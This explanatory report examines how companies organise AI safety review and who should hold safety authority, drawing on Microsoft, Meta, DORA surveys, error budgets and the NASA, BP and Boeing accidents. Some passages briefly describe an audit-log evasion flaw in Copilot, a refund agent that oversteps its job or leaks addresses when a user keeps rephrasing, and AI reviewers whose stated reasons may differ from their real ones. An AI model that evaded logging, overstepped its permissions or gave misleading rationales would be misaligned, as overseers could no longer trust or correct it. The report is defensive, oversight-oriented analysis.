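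Auditing a small random sample of automated reviews can estimate the error rate, but it misses most of the individual errors. Suppose a company conducts 30,000 reviews a year and automates 27,000 of them, and that 1% of the automated ones, 270 projects, contain a new risk that nobody spotted. Auditors who reread a random 2% will look at 540 projects and find about five of the 270, even if they never overlook a risk. They will report an error rate of about 1%, which sounds reassuring, but about 265 risky projects will stay in use.

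They would probably find more by choosing projects based on what had changed, such as a product's first use of memory, a new tool or a new group of users. A company could also send all such changes to an expert before launch, but this would make the queue for the experts longer, as in Garicano's theory.

Microsoft has given part of this job to specialists. In 2025 its Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme to study capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as memory and agents that operate a computer. The programme gives product teams early guidance, which can later become a requirement. This suits capabilities that many products will soon share, but it is less likely to catch a problem specific to one product, which the company may depend on outsiders to find. In one case Microsoft describes, external researchers discovered that attackers could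 use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in customers' central audit log. The company then searched more than 90 million security records and found no evidence that the flaw had harmed customers.

### One charter for fifty businesses

Microsoft's product teams share a standard and a central office that can choose to review their cases. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser arrangement at a multinational with more than 50 business units, which run their own data systems and make their own decisions about AI. Four of the nine authors work at Stanford University and the other five at LVMH, the luxury-goods group. During a one-year project that began in June 2024, they interviewed legal, technical and product staff, collected written answers and read internal documents. They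 focused on AI systems the company had developed itself, such as those for product recommendations and sales forecasts.

The group had a charter of AI principles that formally applied to every unit, but it was still developing a way to check compliance. The researchers found four patterns:

- **Uneven adoption.** Units interpreted the central guidance according to their own priorities, and its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts.
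- **Principles without procedures.** Staff had tools for measuring fairness or explaining a model's output, but when they asked which measures mattered for their own system, they often got no clear answer.
- **Regional and functional differences.** Consent practices and fairness tests varied between countries, while departments such as marketing and forecasting worked with different risk thresholds.
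- **Scattered responsibility.** High-risk projects often had no single escalation path, and a unit might deal with an incident without the rest of the group learning from it.

To fix this, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose dividing the work into three layers. The group sets minimum requirements, including standard documents, a checklist for finding high-risk uses and defined roles. Central specialists provide tools, training and advice. The business units apply all this to their own systems, monitor them and report incidents. The researchers advise the group to prioritize knowing where each unit uses AI and who evaluates it over controlling every step.

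The researchers observed the four patterns at one company, relying on what staff said and wrote. They did not examine code or measure how well any system worked. The remedy is only a proposal, and the study did not test whether units that adopted it had fewer incidents. The remedy is also less definite than Microsoft's arrangement, because a checklist can identify a high-risk use but each company still has to decide who may refuse it.

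### Owners, alerts and rollback

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) considers the problem from an engineering manager's position. In ordinary software, the team that owns a component is also responsible for its faults, and a rise in errors alerts whoever is on call. An AI agent can do serious damage without causing an error. If a refund agent pays the wrong customer, every system involved reports a successful payment and the on-call engineer gets no alert.

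Iyer therefore proposes named owners for things that tend to fall between components, each with an alert and the authority to act. Applied to the refund agent, the proposal looks like this:

| What has an owner | What triggers an alert | What the owner may do |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool the agent uses | The refund tool does something its description doesn't mention | Disable the tool or fix it at a known version |
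| The agent's whole sequence of actions | The agent goes beyond its job, for instance by editing a customer's address | Stop the run and isolate the workflow |
| The connection to another team's system | The agent's fraud scores start to vary more than usual | Roll back both systems together and correct their records |
| The version of the model | The quality of its decisions falls | Restore the old model after checking the effects on other systems |
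| Changes that nobody announced | The supplier updates the model, or someone edits the instructions | Freeze the system until someone has checked the change |

Rollback is difficult when one team's software acts on the output of another team's model. Suppose the refund team's new model produces bad fraud scores on Monday, and the accounts team's software blocks 300 honest customers as a result. On Tuesday the refund team restores the old model, but the customers stay blocked. The refund team has no authority to unblock them, and the accounts team can find nothing wrong with its software. Iyer wants the two teams to name one owner for the connection between their systems, who can order corrections on both sides.

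Iyer says little about on-call duty. An owner who works office hours can't stop a run at three in the morning, so the on-call engineer would also need the power to stop it. Correcting the records could usually wait until the owner arrives.

The evidence for the proposal comes mostly from a model. Iyer defined three types of team and scored how well each could detect, contain and escalate a set of imagined failures, with up to two points per ability. The team that relied most on autonomous AI scored two or less out of six on five failures, while the other types always scored above two. Giving that team owners for its tools, action sequences and connections raised all five scores above two. But Iyer had defined the team as lacking those owners, so the result follows largely from the definition, as Iyer acknowledges.

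Iyer also matched the types of failure to public incidents and consulted three senior engineering managers, who recognised nearly all of the teams and failures from experience or found them plausible. This evidence makes the problem believable, but it doesn't show that naming owners would reduce accidents. Two of the managers wanted the proposed fix for connections between teams but doubted it would happen.

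### Using somebody else's model

Like the retailer, Microsoft sometimes uses another firm's AI application, and the rewritten standard is the first version with a chapter on such cases. The team that wants the application reads the supplier's documentation and checks the planned use against Microsoft's central lists. It can't go ahead with a restricted use, and a sensitive use needs a central review. The team then assesses the risks in its own setting and records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also plans how to monitor the application and how someone can override or halt it.

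The supplier mainly knows the application and the team knows the job, so neither can do the whole assessment. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that turns conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. The supplier trains and updates the model. A central committee at the hospital decides which patient data the supplier may receive and requires a doctor to sign every note. One ward finds that the tool transcribes drug names incorrectly during noisy rounds, so it limits the tool to consulting rooms.

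A year later, the supplier adds a feature that ranks patients by urgency. The hospital hasn't bought anything new, but the tool can now affect who gets care first, which is one of Microsoft's examples of a sensitive use. The committee will review the feature only if someone reads the release notes and realises that it makes the use sensitive. A contract that requires the supplier to announce such features, and to leave them off until the hospital agrees, would make a review more likely.

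Microsoft illustrates its approach with examples from its own departments, many of which use its products much as a customer would. In human resources, Copilot drafts answers to employees' questions, and an adviser reviews and finalises each one. The department reported handling 20% more cases, but it did not report how often advisers corrected a draft, which would be a better measure of safety. On Microsoft's public website, the teams behind a customer-support agent halt deployment themselves if automated tests show that quality has fallen below a set level. Most buyers have no red team or Office of Responsible AI, so they depend more on the supplier's documents and on their own staff noticing problems.

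### Handing routine review to AI

Meta's reviews raise the question of how much of this work a company should give to an AI system. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, a preliminary paper from the University of Oxford, Caputo (2025) looks for answers in American administrative law. Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may develop different goals. It can't check every technical decision, so the law limits what agencies may decide and sets procedures they must follow. Caputo doesn't discuss routine product reviews, but several of the paper's lessons apply to them.

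Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit when it delegates major questions. Caputo suggests that people should similarly keep a large role in setting critical risk thresholds, even if an AI system does the research and proposes a figure. For product reviews, people would define what is high-risk and the AI system would apply their definition. Meta describes its own arrangement this way. Protti writes that people "make the rules" and technology handles the scale.

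Agencies must also give their true reasons, and courts can check that they did so and considered the evidence, even if the judges couldn't have made the technical decision themselves. An AI reviewer can easily produce a reason for every approval, but it is hard to know whether that reason influenced the decision. Caputo hopes that inspecting a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning could eventually provide a better check than people have on human officials. For now, a reviewer's fluent explanation is weak evidence of its real reasons. Microsoft reports that its researchers found significant flaws in a common method of safety testing, in which one AI system judges another's output.

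Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments from the people it would affect, who may know things the agency doesn't. Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider human input too. A company's internal product review has no public comment stage. Teenagers who use Instagram don't see Meta's questionnaire, and outsiders may first learn about a bad approval from its consequences.

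The case for automation is strongest for repetitive work. A reviewer reading her fortieth questionnaire of the day may miss a contradiction that software would catch, and software can compare every project with hundreds of privacy laws. Caputo also cites research in which algorithms made better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges. Once engineers find a fault in an automated reviewer, they can correct it for every later case. Until then, the fault can affect thousands of approvals, whereas human reviewers would probably not all make the same mistake.

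It is still unclear whether an AI reviewer can tell when a case is unlike anything in its rules. A company could test this by giving the system old projects whose problems were discovered only after launch, and counting how many it would have sent to a person. The projects would have to be absent from the system's training data and rule book, because otherwise it might score well only because it had already seen what went wrong.

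## Are software releases safer when outsiders must approve them?

Microsoft and Meta publish little about how much harm their reviews prevent. There is more evidence on ordinary software, because companies change it constantly and usually find out quickly when a change has failed. Many companies have a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that must approve a change before it reaches customers. Some companies set up a board to comply with a regulation. Others do it after a series of failed releases, according to *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by the software vendor Octopus Deploy.

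### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that is now part of Google Cloud. Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), in *Accelerate*, analysed more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations. They measured how well a team delivers software in four ways:

- how often it releases changes
- how long a finished change takes to reach customers (the lead time)
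- how long the team takes to restore service after a failure
- what share of changes damage the service and need a repair (the change fail rate)

In a passage that Octopus Deploy quotes, they report that teams needing approval from a manager or board outside the team did worse on the first three measures, and their change fail rate was no better. Teams whose members reviewed each other's changes, or that had no approval process, delivered better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with delivery performance, according to another passage from the book in *Book thoughts and notes*, a reader's summary.

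DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), the next survey to examine the question, had almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and DORA again found no evidence that approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who understood their approval process and expected a timely answer were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so confusing procedures may explain some of the poor performance.

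DORA's explanation is that outside approval makes releases larger. If a team finishes five changes a day and the board meets every two weeks, about 50 changes wait for each meeting. If something breaks after the team releases them together, any of the 50 could be the cause. The survey data supported this explanation, since more approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases and more failures. But if larger releases fail more often and outside approval still shows no overall link with failure, the boards may also be catching some mistakes.

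### What the surveys cannot show

External approval is linked to slower delivery partly by definition, because lead time includes any time spent waiting for the board. The survey found no link with fewer failures, but such a link would be harder to detect. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that respondents estimated their own change fail rate by choosing a band, the lowest of which was 0–15%. A board that cut failures from 14% to 7% would have left its team in the same band. The lowest-performing group was also small, at 12% of respondents, or roughly 120 people.

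A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether boards cause poor performance or poor performance leads companies to create boards. Suppose one team's changes fail 20% of the time, so its company creates a board and the rate falls to 10%. Another team has no board and has always had a rate of 10%. A researcher who surveys both teams afterwards will find no link between boards and failures, even though the board halved the first team's rate.

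Other differences between companies could also produce a misleading link. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and suggested two causes, heavy approval processes and tightly connected software. A large bank may have both an approval board and old software that is hard to change, so the survey results could make the board look responsible for problems that the software causes.

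Forsgren and colleagues acknowledge that they did no causal analysis, which generally requires randomised studies. They recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to invite their peers, which probably attracted many who already preferred small, fast releases. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote a foreword to their book, wondered how well these people represented the industry and wanted other researchers to confirm the results using different methods.

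A large company could run the missing experiment by sending a random half of its medium-risk changes to the board and the rest to a colleague for review. If 5% of changes normally fail and the board reduces this to 4%, the company would need about 6,700 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What British financial firms' records add

For *Implementing technology change*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, used questionnaires and records of over a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. According to *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, the firms' review boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and some had never rejected one.

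A board that never rejects a change may still be useful, because teams may prepare more carefully when they expect questions, or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. The FCA thought the boards might be acting more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. Such a board can stop two teams from changing connected systems on the same night without rejecting either change.

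A company should track the severity of failures as well as their number. In these records, changes caused 7.4% of all incidents that affected customers, but 24% of those that firms rated as high severity. A board could therefore be worth having even if it left the number of failures unchanged, as long as it prevented the worst ones. DORA's change fail rate would not show this benefit, because it counts a brief slowdown and a day-long outage equally.

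The FCA found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. *The New Change Management*, from the industry analyst Forrester, reports a similar pattern in a separate survey. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or the change fail rate, but effective change management correlated with much better availability. "Effective" is vague, and people may apply it to whatever seems to have worked. Still, these results suggest that companies need to manage changes carefully, and that sending every change to a board is a poor way to do so.

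None of this research studied a central safety team like those at AI developers. DORA's question about outside approval covers both a manager who signs a form and a board, and neither necessarily runs any tests. Specialists who spend a week attacking a product might find faults its own engineers would miss.

### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools increase the number of changes that need checking. From DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) concluded in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. In *DORA 2025*, Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, said the main trade-off is that AI helps teams deliver more but often reduces stability. He told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised, since companies always feel pressure to move faster and stability comes second. Like the earlier surveys, this one can't easily establish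 causation.

Even a small loss of stability matters if the number of changes grows. A team that makes 20 changes a week with a 5% failure rate has one failure a week. If AI doubles its output and the rate rises to 6%, it has 2.4 failures a week. A board that meets for two hours a week could spend six minutes on each of the original 20 changes, but only three on each of the 40. It can approve changes with less thought or let a queue build up, which makes releases larger.

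### An error budget

Google's engineers developed another way to decide when a team may release, which they describe in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Developers usually want to release new features, while the staff who keep a service running would prefer fewer changes. An error budget settles in advance how much failure both groups will accept:

1. Managers and engineers agree on a target, for example that the service must work 99.9% of the time over any 30 days.
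2. The other 0.1% is the budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may fail for 43.2 of them.
3. Monitoring software subtracts each minute of failure from the budget, whatever caused it.
4. The team releases as often as it likes while some of the budget remains.
5. When the budget runs out, the team stops releasing features and works on reliability. It may still release urgent repairs and security fixes.
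6. Normal releases resume when the failures of the past 30 days fit within the budget again.

Suppose a faulty release on day 3 stops the service for 12 minutes, a power failure on day 11 stops it for 20, and a second faulty release on day 19 stops it for 15. The total is 47 minutes, 3.8 over budget, so the team pauses releases. On day 33 the first failure falls outside the 30-day window. The total drops to 35 minutes, and the team can release again if nothing else has gone wrong.

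Without a budget, the on-call engineer would have to persuade the head of product on day 19 that the service had become too unreliable for another launch. The head of product has more authority and a launch date to meet, and "too unreliable" is a matter of opinion. With the budget, the two only have to look up the total. The central team doesn't need to judge each release, and the developers have a good reason to test their work, since an outage this week could delay next week's feature.

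People can still argue about the reliability target, but they do so before anyone has a particular launch to defend. A 99.99% target would leave a budget of only 4.3 minutes of failure a month, and a single bad release could use it up. People also have to agree on what counts as a failure, because a team could stay within its budget by counting a very slow page as working. To keep exceptions to the release freeze rare, the company could let the chief executive lift it for an important customer only twice a year, and record the reason each time.

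### Approved tools and gradual releases

A central team can also influence releases by building the tools that other teams use. It might offer a standard deployment process with access controls, tests and logging built in. Teams that use it need no separate approval, while those that want something else have to explain why. Safe defaults protect even a team that never thought about the danger, whereas Meta's automated review depends on each team describing its project accurately.

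DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends building security controls into shared tools instead of checking every release by hand. Under this approach, colleagues on the team review ordinary changes, and software flags high-risk ones for closer review. The approval board can then focus on coordinating teams and deciding major trade-offs between speed and risk. DORA's 2019 report also suggests automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

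The refund agent's central team could provide a payment tool that gives every refund a unique number and ignores repeated requests. This would prevent a payment that times out from going through twice, both for the refund agent and for every other product that uses the tool. The product team could still write the agent's instructions however it liked. But a fault in the shared tool would affect all of those products at once, and if the tool is slow or awkward, teams will look for reasons to avoid it.

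In a staged release, a new version first goes to a small share of users. Software compares it with the old version and switches those users back if errors exceed a set level. Otherwise, the share grows in steps until everyone has the new version. The company agrees on the stopping rule beforehand, as with an error budget.

Releasing in stages works very well for a fault that crashes the program, since the errors show up within minutes. Mistaken refunds take longer to notice. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 refund claims a month, and new instructions raise its share of mistakes from 0.5% to 2%. If the auditor needs a week to identify a mistaken refund, a full release will produce about 93 of them in that time, while a release to 5% of customers will produce about five. But after one day at 5%, the new version will have handled only about 33 claims, too few to reveal the problem, so a company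 that moves to the next stage every morning gets little protection.

### The refund agent's common and rare mistakes

Error budgets and staged releases work best when failures are frequent enough to count, quickly visible and reversible. Small mistaken refunds come fairly close to meeting these conditions. If the retailer accepts mistakes in 1% of the agent's 20,000 monthly refunds, the budget is 200 mistakes a month. With each refund limited to $100, those mistakes can cost at most $20,000, and the retailer can probably recover some of that. When the budget runs out, the product team might have to stop adding features and lower the agent's refund limit to $50 until the mistakes decrease.

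These mistakes trigger no alert, so the retailer would have to look for them. Suppose the auditor checks 500 random refunds and finds six mistakes. That suggests 240 in the whole month, which is over budget, but the true number could plausibly be between about 90 and 520. The product team will point to the lower figure if it wants to keep releasing. The retailer should decide beforehand whether the auditor's estimate is enough to trigger the freeze, or pay for a larger sample.

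Some mistakes are too serious to manage with an error budget. The agent can read customer records, so it might give one customer's home address to another, perhaps a violent former partner. The retailer can't set an acceptable monthly number of such leaks, and restoring the old version wouldn't undo a leak.

Testing can't rule out a rare leak either. Suppose the retailer runs 3,000 independent test conversations and the agent never reveals an address. If the true rate were one leak in 1,000 conversations, the chance of 3,000 clean tests would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The usual 95% upper bound on the leak rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. At 20,000 conversations a month, that would still allow for about 20 leaks a month.

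As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures is three divided by the number of trials. To bring it down to one in a million, the retailer would need about three million independent conversations without a failure, and they would have to resemble real use. If the testers wrote 30 basic conversations and made a hundred versions of each by changing the names and order numbers, they may have learned little more than they would from 30 tests. A stalker who keeps rephrasing the request until the agent gives in doesn't behave like an ordinary customer, and a new version of the model may behave differently from the one tested.

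A staged release would probably miss the problem too. If 1% of customers used the new agent for a month, the agent would have about 200 conversations. At a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of them would include a leak, in which case the software would move on to the next stage.

The retailer can do more by limiting what the agent can reveal. If the customer-record tool returns only the record of the person who has logged in, the agent never receives anyone else's address. Someone outside the product team should check that limit before release and whenever the tool changes. The product team can still reword the agent's greeting without asking anyone. DORA's surveys mostly measured how approval affected routine changes, so they don't count against this check. Evidence from industries with irreversible accidents is more relevant.

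## What do accidents in hazardous industries show about who should hold safety authority?

NASA, BP and Boeing all employed people whose job was to prevent disasters, and in each organisation somebody noticed signs of danger before anyone died. But they depended on managers who had budgets and deadlines to meet. Much of the reform after the accidents aimed to change who pays safety staff, whom they report to and what they can stop.

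### NASA: Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA on a call not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for very cold weather, which would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA's booster managers objected. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager, and the company reversed its advice. A joint failed during the launch and seven astronauts died. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the argument, and nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

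After the 1986 Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with its own staff and direct authority across NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created an office that year, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that its head lacked direct authority and that safety staff around the agency still depended on the programmes for funding.

That board was investigating the loss of another seven astronauts, who died when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home. In January 2003 a piece of foam had broken off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the wing. A team of engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but programme managers decided they didn't need any. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and the managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

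NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". In practice, the engineers couldn't even get a photograph. The board traced this weakness partly to how NASA organised its safety work:

- **Money.** Each programme "bought" services from a space centre's safety department, so a programme's budget determined how much checking it received, and the safety experts' jobs depended on the programme they were checking.
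- **Overlapping roles.** One official represented the space centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process. He ran a review that was supposed to be an independent assessment of his own activities.
- **Expertise.** Safety staff couldn't do detailed analyses themselves. In meetings they had to accept the programme's engineering or argue against people who nearly always knew more.

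NASA headquarters set goals for its programmes and left them to write what Hale and colleagues call action rules, which specify how to meet those goals. The board thought this could work only if safety staff had more independence than NASA had ever given them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority outside the shuttle programme. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in a report by the aviation journalist Warwick. Under the recommendation, published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could waive technical standards and decide which events counted as anomalies. It would also verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The programme could not then have reclassified foam strikes as a maintenance issue on its own.

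NASA carried out much of this, though not exactly as the board had described. It set up a technical authority under its chief engineer and an engineering and safety centre, which NASA said was providing independent tests and reviews across the agency. SpaceRef reported that the group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight felt NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. However, seven of the group's members separately criticised NASA's leadership. In 2006 NASA moved the technical authority into the engineering departments of its space centres, closer to the projects, but kept its funding separate from project funding.

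In June 2006, NASA's safety chief and chief engineer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might come off another part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove he was right. But he had heard the objection and took responsibility for rejecting it, which the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch never had the chance to do.

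The reform therefore guaranteed the safety chief a hearing but not a veto. In 2002, a task force had suggested that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" to each launch. With such a key, the safety chief could have stopped Discovery from launching.

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68%. The record is therefore too short to show that the new structure made flights safer. NASA also redesigned the tank and inspected shuttles in orbit, so any improvement may have come from those changes.

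### BP: Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

At BP, individual refinery managers held most of the authority. On 23 March 2005, workers at the Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation column while restarting a unit. In *Texas City refinery explosion*, the forensic engineer Brady recounts how the escaping hydrocarbons caught fire and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

Shortly before the explosion, consultants who surveyed the refinery's workforce reported an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident. According to the site's safety plan for 2005, someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP's senior executives nevertheless kept pressing for cost cuts. A separate panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP gave refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected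 of them on process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks).

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins generalized from this case. A safety engineer who reports to the head of a business unit depends on that person for pay and promotion. The unit head is responsible for this year's profit, while a major accident may not happen for decades, if ever. The engineer therefore learns which warnings are welcome, and each manager further up can soften the message again. Hopkins proposes that safety engineers report through a separate line, from the site up to a senior executive with no production targets, so that a warning can reach the top without passing through anyone whose budget it threatens.

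His evidence comes mainly from documents and testimony that accident inquiries collected. Brady likewise argues that BP's reporting lines kept the company from seeing process risk and that the company rewarded decisions at odds with managing that risk. Bonuses at Texas City depended much more on costs than on safety, and the safety part counted injuries to workers, which a manager can reduce with handrails and gloves even while the pipes corrode. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board during its investigation, thought a company's bonuses and promotions reflect its real culture, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Corporate culture key to safety performance* (2007).

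On 20 April 2010, BP executives flew to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico to present its crew with a safety award. An explosion killed 11 people two hours after the presentation, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Out of sight, out of mind*. In between, a pressure test gave abnormal readings, a sign that the well was leaking. Anyone on board had the right to stop the job, but the crew and BP's representatives on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings.

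A presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout found management failures at BP and two of its contractors, including decisions that saved time and money without properly assessing the risks. BP then created a safety and operational risk division under an executive who reported to the chief executive. The division placed its own staff in the business units, with the power to intervene in their work. The US government split up its offshore agency, which had both collected revenue from drilling and regulated its safety.

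There is good reason to doubt that reporting lines caused these accidents. BP had recently separated engineering from operations in its Gulf drilling group, much as Hopkins would recommend. Three days before the explosion, John Guide, who managed the rig's work from shore, emailed his boss to complain about the engineers' last-minute changes and asked, "What is my authority?" Hopkins could reply that a few weeks is too short a trial, and that BP had separated the two groups without making clear who could decide what. But the email is at least evidence that changing reporting lines can create a new danger while people adjust.

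BP's other US refineries worked under the same decentralised system and didn't explode that year. Old equipment and a poorly supervised restart also contributed to the Texas City explosion. On the rig, many of the people who misread the danger worked for contractors, so BP's internal reporting lines can explain only part of what they did.

Investigators have often blamed culture instead. The National Academies note that inquiries into Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and several other disasters identified a culture that put too little weight on safety compared with efficiency or shareholder value. The Columbia board thought a culture can persist even through reorganisations. But Hopkins, whose working paper "Why safety cultures don't work" is discussed in *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), argued in later work that structure creates culture. For example, an executive can't order people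 to care about corrosion, but can stop tying the corrosion engineer's bonus to production.

The two explanations are hard to separate because leaders who care little about safety are also likely to give safety engineers a weak position. An inquiry after an accident will find both problems. Hopkins's proposal has the practical advantage that a board can check within a week whether a company has adopted it.

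### Boeing: approval from inside the company

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of new aircraft on its behalf because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this power, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

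Boeing had always paid these employees. Under an older system, the FAA appointed them and they dealt directly with its specialists. From 2009, Boeing managers chose them and supervised their work for the FAA, so they reported through the company that wanted the approval.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds if the software activated by mistake, but in 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor would be a danger. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and 346 people died.

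A US House of Representatives committee investigating the crashes found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the pilot's slow reaction, although several of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of it. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of those employees, in which 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey can't show that pressure affected any particular approval, but Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to the new software. Doing so could have led the FAA to require simulator training for the MAX, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed that training.

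In the delegation model, this is a case where the delegate has a large bias and knows facts that only it can see. The FAA could have compensated for the bias by checking more of the work, but it didn't know enough about the software to realise that it should.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 without abolishing it. The FAA must now approve each of these employees individually and provide advisers they can consult. Managers who interfere with the employees' work for the FAA face penalties. Manufacturers can still approve familiar parts, but the FAA must review their assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of certain new or unusual safety-critical features.

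Boeing still pays the employees. In 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by changing whom the employees report to. Some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to lay off first.

### Independence and distance

The three cases don't favour either central or local control as such. NASA controlled the shuttle programme tightly from the centre, with flight rules for every contingency it could imagine, and its managers overruled engineers who had good reasons to worry. BP let local managers decide too much. At Boeing, the central authority was a government agency that had handed decisions to the company without keeping enough knowledge to check them.

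In all three cases, someone with a schedule or a budget to protect had power over the people who were meant to raise objections. The right to stop work did little to correct this. NASA's employees had that right in theory and the rig's crew had it in practice, but to use it, a worker has to be sure enough of a danger to delay colleagues and superiors who see none. The pressure to keep working can be just as strong during a disaster. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, the managers of two connected platforms kept pumping oil for a time, and the public inquiry criticised them for not stopping sooner. The fire killed 167 people, according to the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018).

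A company doesn't make its safety staff independent just by moving them into a separate building or department. The Columbia board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion. Naval Reactors' headquarters staff regularly rotate into field posts, so they know the daily work well. The fleet operates the reactors within limits that Naval Reactors sets, and fleet commanders can't relax those limits to meet a schedule.

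| Group | Close to the work? | Who controls its pay or budget? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's shuttle safety staff before 2003 | Mostly | The programme they checked | They had little capacity for independent analysis |
| Boeing employees approving parts for the FAA | Yes | Boeing | Several knew of the pilot's slow reaction, and the FAA apparently never heard of it |
| FAA managers | Less so | The US government | They sided with Boeing against their own specialists on protecting the MAX's rudder cables |
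| Naval Reactors | Yes | The Navy and the Department of Energy, separately from the fleet | No reactor accident in more than 5,500 reactor-years up to 2003 |

The example of the FAA managers suggests that separate pay isn't enough to keep safety staff independent. Boeing didn't employ them, but they worked with the company for years and depended on it for information. A safety group needs separate funding and enough expertise of its own to dispute what the product team tells it. Being close to the work helps build that expertise, but it also makes friendships and shared habits of thought more likely. Rotating people between field posts and headquarters is one way to build expertise without leaving anyone in the same team for a decade.

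### The organisations that didn't fail

Dekker's objection to looking only at flights that crashed applies to these inquiries too. Suppose 100 companies run dangerous plants. Safety engineers report to business units in 80 of them and have a separate reporting line in the other 20. Four of the 80 have a disaster, as does one of the 20. The disaster rate is 5% in both groups, so the reporting structure made no difference. But someone who reads only the five inquiries will see that 80% of the failures happened where safety engineers reported to business units, and could wrongly blame that structure.

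The Columbia board tried to correct for this by studying successful organisations as well. It compared NASA with the Navy's submarine safety programme (SUBSAFE), Naval Reactors, and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the two groups may have used different rockets, and a military customer may have been willing to spend more on each one. The board also chose these organisations because they had done well, so its comparison left out any that had the same structure but failed.

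The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme offers a better comparison, because it shows the same navy before and after a change of rules. The Navy set it up two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. To adapt its requirements, programme managers need approval from both the organisation that owns the technical requirements and the one that verifies compliance. An admiral told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines also improved in other ways over those decades, but this record provides stronger evidence than any single inquiry does that strict, independent control of exceptions can prevent accidents.

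### Should AI companies copy nuclear power and aviation?

David Robinson thinks AI companies should learn from these industries. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework. When he left in October 2026, he published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he mainly objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge.

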